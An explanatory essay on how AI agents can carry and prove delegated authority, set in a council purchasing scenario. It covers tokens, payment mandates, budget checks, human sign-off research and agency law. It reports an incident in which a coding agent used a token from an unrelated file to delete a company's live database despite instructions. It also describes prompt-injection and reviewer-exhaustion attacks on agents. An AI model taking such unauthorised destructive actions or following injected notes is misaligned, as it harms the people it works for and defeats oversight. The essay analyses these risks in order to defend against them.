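*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities. The rest run them on employees' logins or on shared keys, which may not identify even the person. Browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet are especially hard to tell from their users. The proposed Web Bot Auth would let such an agent sign its requests to a website. The signature would identify the platform behind the agent, but would not show what the user had allowed it to do.

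### A token that names the officer and the agent

Most alternatives build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The officer logs in to the council's login server, and the agent proves its own identity there. She approves what the agent may do, and the server issues a signed token, which the agent sends with each order. The purchasing system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the order falls within the permission. A simplified token might look like this:

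```
{
  "iss": "council-login-server",           // who issued the token
  "sub": "purchasing-officer",             // whose authority the agent uses
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-1" },  // which agent is using it
  "aud": "council-purchasing-system",      // which system may accept it
  "scope": "orders.create",                // what the agent may do
  "max_order_gbp": 5000,                   // limit on each order
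  "exp": 1796662800                        // 5 p.m., Monday 7 December 2026
}
```

The "sub" and "act" fields are the main improvement on a borrowed login, because they let the log record that the agent placed the order under the officer's authority. The "max_order_gbp" field is invented, and the council would have to program its purchasing system to enforce it. An ordinary OAuth scope is only a label such as "create orders".

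Earlier in 2025, South and other researchers had proposed this kind of arrangement, which they called authenticated delegation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes such proposals as linking users, agents and permissions through identity protocols.

A token's contents do not change after the server issues it, as Ibrahim and Li point out in *Overlaying Governance* (2026). If the officer moves to another department at noon, her agent's token may keep working until five. The purchasing system can avoid this by checking each order with the login server, or the server can broadcast a warning when it cancels a token. South also suggests capping how many times an agent can use a token, to limit the damage from a late cancellation.

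Somebody also has to choose the limits. South expects people who face thousands of permission requests to approve them by reflex. In one remedy he describes, the user approves an instruction in plain language, and AI helps turn it into exact rules that ordinary software enforces. The enforcement may be reliable, but the translation is a weak point. If the officer writes "don't spend too much on furniture" and the AI system turns that into £2,000 an order, the system has set a limit she hasn't approved.

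### When one agent hands work to another

When the purchasing agent passes the cleaning order to the marketplace's agent, the second agent should receive less authority than the first, perhaps enough for one order of cleaning products up to £300 within the next hour. South calls this scope attenuation, and it should happen at every hand-over. The system at the end of the chain must also be able to trace the authority back to the officer.

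The first agent can give another agent narrower access in two main ways. It can ask the login server for a narrower token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or it can use a type of token that lets its holder add restrictions without contacting the server, with cryptography preventing later agents from removing them. But if the officer cancels the first agent's access, there is no clear way to immediately cancel every token further down the chain.

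Narrowing limits what the marketplace's agent can do, but the officer still needs permission to let an outside company choose the supplier.

Official standards for this were at an early stage when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed them on 28 April 2026. At the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, a draft called AIMS combined existing standards into an architecture for agents. It was an individual submission, and its security sections were unfinished. NIST, the US standards agency, had published a concept paper that named five areas of focus but gave no guidance on implementation. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced an initiative on agent standards in February. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handled a single hand-over well, but no standard in use could verify a longer chain of them.

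### The token in an unrelated file

Many companies rely on tokens that grant very broad permissions and don't identify the agent using them. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent used one of these tokens to destroy the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

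A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting data. With one request, the agent deleted the live database and its backups within nine seconds.

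The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Both companies said the data was later recovered, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

The agent had technical access without permission. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that he had never asked it to delete anything. Its claim about guessing, like any agent's account of itself, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Railway's system accepted the request because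 the token was genuine.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. If he is right, Crane was wrong about environments and could have kept the token away from the live database. But these limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab does not describe a token that can change web domains but cannot delete data, so Crane's complaint about operations seems fair. Railway now delays these deletions for 48 hours so customers can undo them.

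Crane also argues that written instructions to an agent cannot be the only safeguard. His agent had instructions not to run destructive commands but did so anyway.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties authority to a particular purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure login. AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or do. One mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a linked one covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it.

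AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways of buying. In the one where the user is present, the agent puts together an order and the merchant signs it. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows the user the order and the payment, and she signs a mandate for each. The merchant then checks that the order she approved matches the one it signed. If anyone changes the price after she signs, the check fails.

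If the user will be absent when the purchase is made, she signs an open mandate in advance, which sets conditions and names the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds a purchase that meets them, it uses that key to sign a closed mandate for that purchase. The merchant and payment companies check the closed mandate against her conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Before she leaves, the agent has to state its interpretation of her request, and she confirms it.

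The more precise an open mandate is, the more it proves about the officer's decision, as with any instruction given in advance. The conditions can list acceptable products and quantities. If the officer lists nine grades of salt, the mandate shows only that she would accept any of them, and the agent chooses which one.

According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), the signatures and expiry times in a mandate guarantee that nobody has altered it, that it comes from the right keys and that it has not expired. AP2's documentation speaks of proof of the user's intent, which is more than these checks establish. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, found that misleading catalogue entries and other untrusted information can manipulate an agent before anyone signs. The mandates can then be valid even though the user did not intend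 the purchase. For example, a supplier might falsely list a cheap grade of salt as suitable for minus ten degrees. The agent picks it, the screen accurately shows the grade and price, and the officer signs.

### Checking the organisation's own record

An OAuth token or a mandate starts with a grant from the user, and neither normally shows that the user had the authority she delegated. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that starts with the organisation instead, designed by ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software.

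The organisation keeps a record of who may act for it, in what role, up to what limits and with whose agreement. Every change produces a new version. If the record allows it, someone with authority under the record may give a registered agent narrower authority. When the agent proposes a payment, software checks it against the current record and the authority given to the agent. The software also calculates a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the payee, amount or other material details. If the payment passes the checks, the system sets aside the money and issues a credential that works once, for that payment only.

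In the paper's example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments up to $100,000, with a second approver above $25,000. She lets an agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent may prepare a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, but Jane and a second person must approve that exact payment before it goes out. An approver needs the authority to make the payment herself, and her approval does not raise the agent's limits for later payments.

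A copied credential is also useless without the matching key. That requirement would have made the token in PocketOS's file harder to misuse, unless the key was stored with it.

This comes closer than OAuth or AP2 to answering the question a court would ask first, whether this person had the power and could pass it on. The grant has a field for whether the agent may delegate further. But the record contains only what the organisation believes about its powers. The London dock board would have listed its port manager as authorised to suspend dockers, and every check would have passed even though the suspensions were void.

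Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol also cannot stop someone from deceiving an authorised person about an invoice, and cannot correct a source that supplies wrong data. The paper describes an architecture from the company that offers it and reports no trial, so it is unclear how well the protocol works in practice.

### Twelve orders of £4,800

Suppose the council's agent places twelve orders of £4,800 with one supplier. Each is below the officer's £5,000 limit, but together they cost £57,600, which is above the committee's £50,000 threshold. The eleventh order should go to the committee, because it brings the total from £48,000 to £52,800. The agent may cross the threshold without trying to hide anything, just by ordering salt whenever a depot runs low.

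| Design | What the check compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own login | Each order with her £5,000 limit | Accepts all twelve |
| OAuth token with a limit per order | Each order with £5,000 | Accepts all twelve |
| OAuth token that works ten times | Each order with £5,000, and the number of uses | Stops after ten |
| AP2 mandate with an amount range | Each payment with the range | Accepts all twelve if the mandate allows repeat use |
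| One AP2 mandate with a £50,000 budget | The running total under that mandate | Stops the eleventh |
| Provable Authority with a £50,000 limit per supplier | Money already spent or set aside | Stops the eleventh or sends it for approval |

The results for the first two designs assume that the purchasing system does not add up the orders itself. If it does, it catches the eleventh order as well with a borrowed login as with any other design.

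The ten-use token works because ten orders of at most £5,000 cannot exceed £50,000. But it would also block an eleventh order for a £20 box of pens, and the count restarts when the server issues a new token.

For a budget to work, somebody has to keep a running total and check it before paying. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a payment system for agents, states the guarantee in a formula. If each accepted request has a cost c and the budget is B, then

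c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + … ≤ B

however many requests the agent makes. With B at £50,000, the system accepts the tenth order because £48,000 is within the budget, and rejects the eleventh because £52,800 is not.

The guarantee applies to one budget period at a time. If the budget is monthly, six orders in December and six in January cost £28,800 each month, and neither month triggers a check. The council therefore has to specify what period the £50,000 covers, and its software has to use the same period.

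AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification includes a total budget for mandates that the agent may reuse. The budget helps only if one mandate covers all the orders. If the officer signs a new mandate for each order, each has its own total, and none comes near £50,000. AP2 also forbids a shopping agent from presenting another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the last one, a rule meant to stop one mandate from covering several orders. But the agent is responsible for following that rule, and the agent is the component the council is trying to control.

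A running total can also fail when two requests arrive at once. After nine orders the council has spent £43,200. If two agents each propose another £4,800 at the same moment, each reads £43,200, calculates a new total of £48,000 and goes ahead, so the council spends £52,800. Reserving the money before payment prevents this, because the first request reserves £4,800 and leaves only £2,000 for the second. In Blackburn and colleagues' example, two $4,000 payments arrive together when the agent has $5,000 left for the month, and only one succeeds.

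All of these checks depend on someone entering the committee's rule as a limit. If the council enters the £5,000 limit but forgets the £50,000 one, even the most elaborate design will approve all twelve orders and record them in detail.

### What a valid credential leaves open

The designs help most with the question of delegation. A token with "sub" and "act" fields shows who gave authority to which agent, and a narrowed chain shows how much of that authority each later agent received. Provable Authority also shows what the organisation's record allowed at the time. A court would still have to compare that record with the statute.

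Credentials and mandates are little help with dictation. The staff who cancelled the humanities grants had McDonald's permission to use his name, so a token naming him as the user and them as the actors would have been accurate. It would usefully have shown who really sent the notices, but not that he had objected the day before.

Credentials can make fettering worse, because they enforce a rule without exception. If the council builds the officer's ban on early payments into its payment system, the system will withhold the roofers' £3,000, and the record will prove that it applied the rule correctly. AP2 lets a merchant that is unsure it can meet a user's conditions require the user to return and confirm them, and Provable Authority lets an organisation pause a payment for an authorised reviewer. The council would still have to make a frozen bank account a reason to involve a person.

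The best evidence of whether anyone made a decision is an AP2 mandate that the officer signs while present. It proves that someone with her credentials approved this exact order on a screen that showed it accurately. An open mandate proves that she approved the conditions, and an ordinary OAuth token proves only that she let the agent place orders. None of them can prove that she considered whether the depot needed salt. If she signs all twelve mandates on Friday afternoon without reading them, every signature will be valid, and only the timestamps may suggest that she rushed.

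## Whether a sign-off carries any judgement

A sign-off is a person's recorded approval of an action that an AI agent proposes. The purchasing officer's signature can be genuine and the order accurate even if she gave the order no thought. Researchers and developers have begun to measure how carefully people consider an agent's actions when approving them, and the law has had to define how much consideration a human reviewer must give.

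### Three ways to control what an agent does

In the simplest design, a person must approve each action. If the agent proposes an order for salt, the software doesn't place it until the officer clicks to approve.

In a second design, another AI model reviews the agent's actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's computer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, the software can send the request to a separate reviewing agent instead of stopping for a person. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer method or ask the user. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar auto mode. Its reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so they cannot sway it.

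The third design uses standing rules, and many products combine designs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

For the council, a reviewing model can stop a bad order but can no more decide to buy than the purchasing agent can.

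### An experiment with a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three designs. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the same AI assistant through a simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 overreached. These included buying $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

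One group of 34 people approved or refused each of the 18 actions. A second group of 44 decided on only 10, including all 7 that overreached, because a model had already allowed the other 8. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

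The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who approved every action and 54% for those helped by the model's automatic review. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they took time to set up, and the total time people spent was not reliably shorter.

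Participants mostly used the rules to put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In this group 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants personally approved 133 of them, and rules set to "allow" let through the other 15.

Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions the software asked them about. People asked to review every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. If the rule-writers had been as strict, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, much the same as the people who reviewed every action. The experiment does not show why the rule-writers were more lenient. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs.

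Yan lists several limitations. The study covered one scripted day with no real money at stake, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

An action counted as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not the participant wanted it. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant telephone the airport, and some may have been glad of the call. A traveller who considers $12 insurance and buys it has used her own judgement. So the experiment is good evidence that people let agents widen their tasks when asked, but weaker evidence that those people were not paying attention.

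### What a high approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests without judgement, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and tiredness cannot be the reason. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people are quite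 willing to object when they face a choice they can understand and care about.

Anthropic measured attention directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But these limitations seem unlikely to account for the 86% miss rate or for the drop in blocking after many prompts.

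The decline suggests that each extra request makes the others less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of one system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and another that refers 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second system's reviewer is ready to approve a harmful one, even though that system looks more cautious. An attacker can exploit this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to exhaust reviewers or to show them reassuring summaries.

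Software practitioners describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their care in self-reports like these. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, so they were still paying attention, but selectively.

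Long use may also weaken the skills that review needs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation get less practice at the work and so become worse at noticing when it goes wrong. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation. The argument is still plausible for the officer, who may no longer know the going price of road salt after two years of approving the agent's choices.

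Replacing her with a reviewing model would remove the fatigue but introduce different mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, Anthropic found that its reviewing model missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks Claude to tidy up proposed code changes, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite their history. The council's reviewing model could make the same mistake if it took an instruction to restock the depot as permission to change supplier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

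### What the officer sees before she approves

An attentive reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or could have, including cases of lost data and leaked passwords. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, often because the user had turned the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. People mostly report serious failures, so these counts do not show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

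Zhong and colleagues propose holding the agent's changes in a temporary layer, so that the user can review their combined effect at the end and discard anything unwanted. Likewise, if the council's agent held its orders until five o'clock, the officer could see the day's spending with each supplier before any order went out.

A harmful action can also look harmless because the harm depends on earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

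In a test of four approval screens, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added technical details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in one place, for instance that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

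| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 400 orders at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Technical details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 2.6 hours |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 3.7 hours |

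More information clearly went with fewer unsafe approvals. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain: it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so participants had good reason to suspect every one, and an officer who sees two bad orders in 400 would probably do worse.

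The screen also depends on the software that works out the consequence. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would see no warning about the rest. But some consequences are easy to calculate. For instance, the screen could show that the eleventh £4,800 order from one supplier needs the committee's approval, which the officer could hardly work out from the order alone.

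### What the law expects of a human reviewer

In 2018 Europe's data protection authorities finalised guidelines on how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. After *SCHUFA*, a credit score may still count as an automated decision even when the lender using it makes a genuine decision of its own.

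The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found the reviewers' involvement little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what they were qualified to judge, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person. In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in allocating work. These rulings put the burden on the companies, which hold the evidence, since a dismissed driver can't know how a reviewer handled the case.

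The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law and treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act allows more automated decisions than the EU rule does, but keeps tighter limits where sensitive data is involved. For significant automated decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a person merely rubber-stamps the output, the organisation has still made an automated decision, probably without the required safeguards.

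Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. Rules for AI systems built into regulated products start to apply in 2028.

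Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can. The objection applies to Article 14, which requires awareness of over-reliance but sets no maximum workload and no minimum rate at which an overseer must catch errors. A provider could satisfy much of the article with a clear display and a stop button, and a deployer could then assign one person 400 decisions to review.

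An extreme example of workload from before AI agents comes from American health insurance. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that the insurer's software compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 15,000 hours if each claim had taken three minutes. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, did not use AI and helped to pay routine claims faster.

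Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others continue. He found it plausible that Cigna had breached health plans that promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. He was ruling only on the complaint and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors had done. His reasoning still resembles the administrative cases on who must decide, since it suggests that a doctor's name on a batch of denials may not satisfy a plan that promises a doctor's decision.

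### Whether requiring a human makes matters worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that they can do harm. People are generally poor at the oversight the policies require. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because a human reviewer gives the impression that somebody will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

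This could easily happen at the council. Its managers might have refused to let an agent place 400 orders a week alone, but agreed because the officer would approve each one. If she approves them without reading them, the council has taken a risk that its managers would have refused.

Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that it suited the decision and to produce evidence that people could oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review that justification. This is more demanding than Article 14 because the agency would have to test the people as well as the software.

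One reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems may also give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected or answer for the result. The council owes a supplier's hardship request consideration that a more accurate model would not provide. A more practical reply, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that oversight fails partly because nobody designs for it. They suggest building in pauses at important points, rotating reviewers and training people to recognise their own fatigue.

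Both replies have force, but neither justifies a sign-off by someone who does not read what they are signing. An officer who has never opened the supplier's letter has given it no consideration, let alone dignified consideration. The suggested improvements are a reason to test whether they work at this council, which is much what Green asks for. His argument is strongest against a reviewer whose only job is to catch errors and who has no realistic chance of catching them.

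### How many orders an officer can read

The purchasing officer gets through the week's 400 orders in 40 minutes, at six seconds each. Six seconds is long enough to see a supplier's name and a price. Opening the quotation, checking the stock and asking whether the council needs the goods takes about three minutes an order, or 20 hours for the week. If she has five hours a week for this work, she can check 100 orders this way.

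The council can work this out before it switches the agent on. If it wants someone to read every order, it needs either four officers with five hours each or an agent that combines small orders into about 100 larger ones, within the £5,000 limit. Otherwise it has designed a process in which most approvals will be nominal, however conscientious the officer is.

Once the agent is running, the approval log provides some evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and what the screen showed them. If the approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings indicate. But timing is better evidence of inattention than of attention. A reviewer who approves a four-page quotation in six seconds cannot have read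 it, but one who takes three minutes may simply have been interrupted by a phone call.

### Testing attention with planted orders

A more direct test is to plant orders she should reject. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests giving reviewers proposals that contain a material error, with the software blocking each one before it can take effect. The council might plant five such orders a week for four weeks, such as for the wrong grade of salt or for chairs the library already has.

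Suppose she approves 14 of the 20. The observed rate is 70%, but 20 orders is a small sample. A standard method, the Wilson interval, estimates the range of underlying rates that fit the result. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of planted orders and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives a probable miss rate of roughly 48% to 85% for errors like these. She is reading at least some of what she approves, because a person who approved everything would have passed all 20.

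The range is too wide for fine comparisons. If the council introduced a better screen and she then approved 10 of another 20, the new range would be about 30% to 70%, which overlaps much of the old one. If she approved 70 of 100 planted orders, the range would narrow to about 60% to 78%, but planting 100 orders at five a week would take 20 weeks.

The result also depends on which errors the council plants. An order for 4,000 chairs is easier to spot than one for a slightly unsuitable grade of salt, so the planted errors should resemble the mistakes the agent makes. The officer should know that tests happen, but not when. If she fails one, the council should examine her workload first. Disciplining her for missing errors at a pace the council set would make her the scapegoat that Green warns about.

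### Reading the riskiest quarter

With five hours, the officer can spend 45 seconds on each of the 400 orders or three minutes on each of 100. The better choice depends on how much more she notices in three minutes and how well the council can pick the 100.

Suppose that 20 of the week's orders are bad, and she spots 25% of bad orders when she spends 45 seconds on each order and 80% when she spends three minutes. Suppose also that a risk score, based on features such as new suppliers, unusual prices and running totals near £50,000, puts 14 of the 20 in the riskiest quarter of orders. All these figures are invented.

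| How she spends five hours | Bad orders she looks at | Chance of spotting each | Expected number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds on all 400 | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| 3 minutes on the riskiest 100 | 14 | 80% | 11.2 |
| 3 minutes on 100 chosen at random | 5 | 80% | 4 |

Concentrating her attention more than doubles the number of bad orders she catches, but only because the score is reasonably good. She catches more this way only if the share of all bad orders that fall in the chosen quarter, multiplied by 80%, exceeds 25%. That share therefore has to be above 31%, and a quarter chosen at random would contain only 25%. She should also read a few low-scoring orders at random each week, or nobody will find out which bad orders get low scores.

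This reduces errors, but it leaves 300 orders that she has not considered. If she signs them all, those signatures still carry no judgement. She can deal with many of these orders honestly through precise standing rules, like her instruction for restocking one grade of road salt. The log should then record the rule as the basis for approval, without a signature that suggests she read the order. As Yan's participants show, this can fail if she sets most of her rules to "ask", because the 300 orders then come back to her for approval.

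Orders that no rule settles still need a person, whatever their risk score, and so do hardship requests. If ten requests arrive in a week and each takes six minutes, they use up one of her five hours, leaving her time to read 80 orders instead of 100.

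## When an AI agent's act binds the person it acts for

Suppose a council's purchasing officer, whose own spending limit is £5,000, tells the council's AI agent to spend no more than £1,000 on library furniture. The agent orders 40 chairs at £120 each. The supplier, who can't see whether anybody at the council read the order first, makes the chairs and sends a bill for £4,800. That is within the officer's limit but nearly five times what she allowed the agent to spend. Nobody with the power to buy the chairs decided to buy them, but the council may still have to pay.

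### If a human assistant had ordered the chairs

The law of agency lets one person make contracts for another. A legal agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. An instruction to furnish the library would normally include authority to arrange delivery. But if the officer had told an assistant to spend at most £1,000, the assistant would have no actual authority to spend £4,800.

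The council might still have to pay if the assistant had apparent authority. This exists when the other side reasonably believes that someone can act for the principal, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one of its directors, Mr Kapoor, act as managing director without ever appointing him to the post. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal made the company pay because the board had let him act in a role that ordinarily includes hiring architects.

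An assistant can't normally create apparent authority by claiming that he may spend £5,000. A supplier who knows about the £1,000 limit can't rely on apparent authority either. If the council had paid for several of the assistant's earlier orders of about £4,000, the supplier would have a good case. If he worked in the mail room and had never bought anything, the council would probably owe nothing unless it later adopted the order. If the council owed nothing, the supplier could sue the assistant, because anyone who acts for a principal implicitly promises that he has authority.

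### Why the law treats software as a tool

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that carries great weight with judges, takes the view that a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. It describes programs as, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". It defines agency as requiring both sides to agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control, and software can't give legal consent. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) calls this view the apparent consensus, but notes that the words "at present" leave room for change and that some scholars reject the view.

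English judges dealt with simpler machines in much the same way. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine at the entrance to a car park. Lord Denning held that the company had made its offer by keeping the machine ready for customers, and that the driver accepted by driving up to it. No employee had to know he was there. The company was bound at that moment, so it couldn't rely on extra conditions the ticket mentioned.

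If the agent is a tool, the question of whether it exceeded its authority does not arise. The order for chairs is the council's own, and the £1,000 limit is a private intention the supplier never heard about. Contract law generally holds people to what they appear to have agreed, so the council probably has to pay.

This can be harsher than the law of agency. Suppose the council had set up the agent only to manage the library's calendar, and the agent found a way to order chairs through the council's account. The agent would be in much the same position as the assistant from the mail room, whose order would not have bound the council under the law of agency. But the supplier would see an ordinary customer order, and the council might have to honour it.

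The two approaches will often lead to the same result, because a council that gives an AI agent a purchasing account and pays its bills would usually give a human buyer apparent authority by doing the same. Under the tool rule, a contract can also fail for mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when he meant the same price per piece. There were about three skins to the pound, so he was asking roughly a third of the usual price. The buyer must have realised the mistake and could not enforce the contract.

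If the officer had told the supplier's sales manager by phone that she had £1,000 to spend, the council would have a similar defence. A digital mandate that showed the supplier the £1,000 limit should have the same effect. A limit that appears only in the agent's instructions gives the council much less protection.

### Statutes on automated contracts

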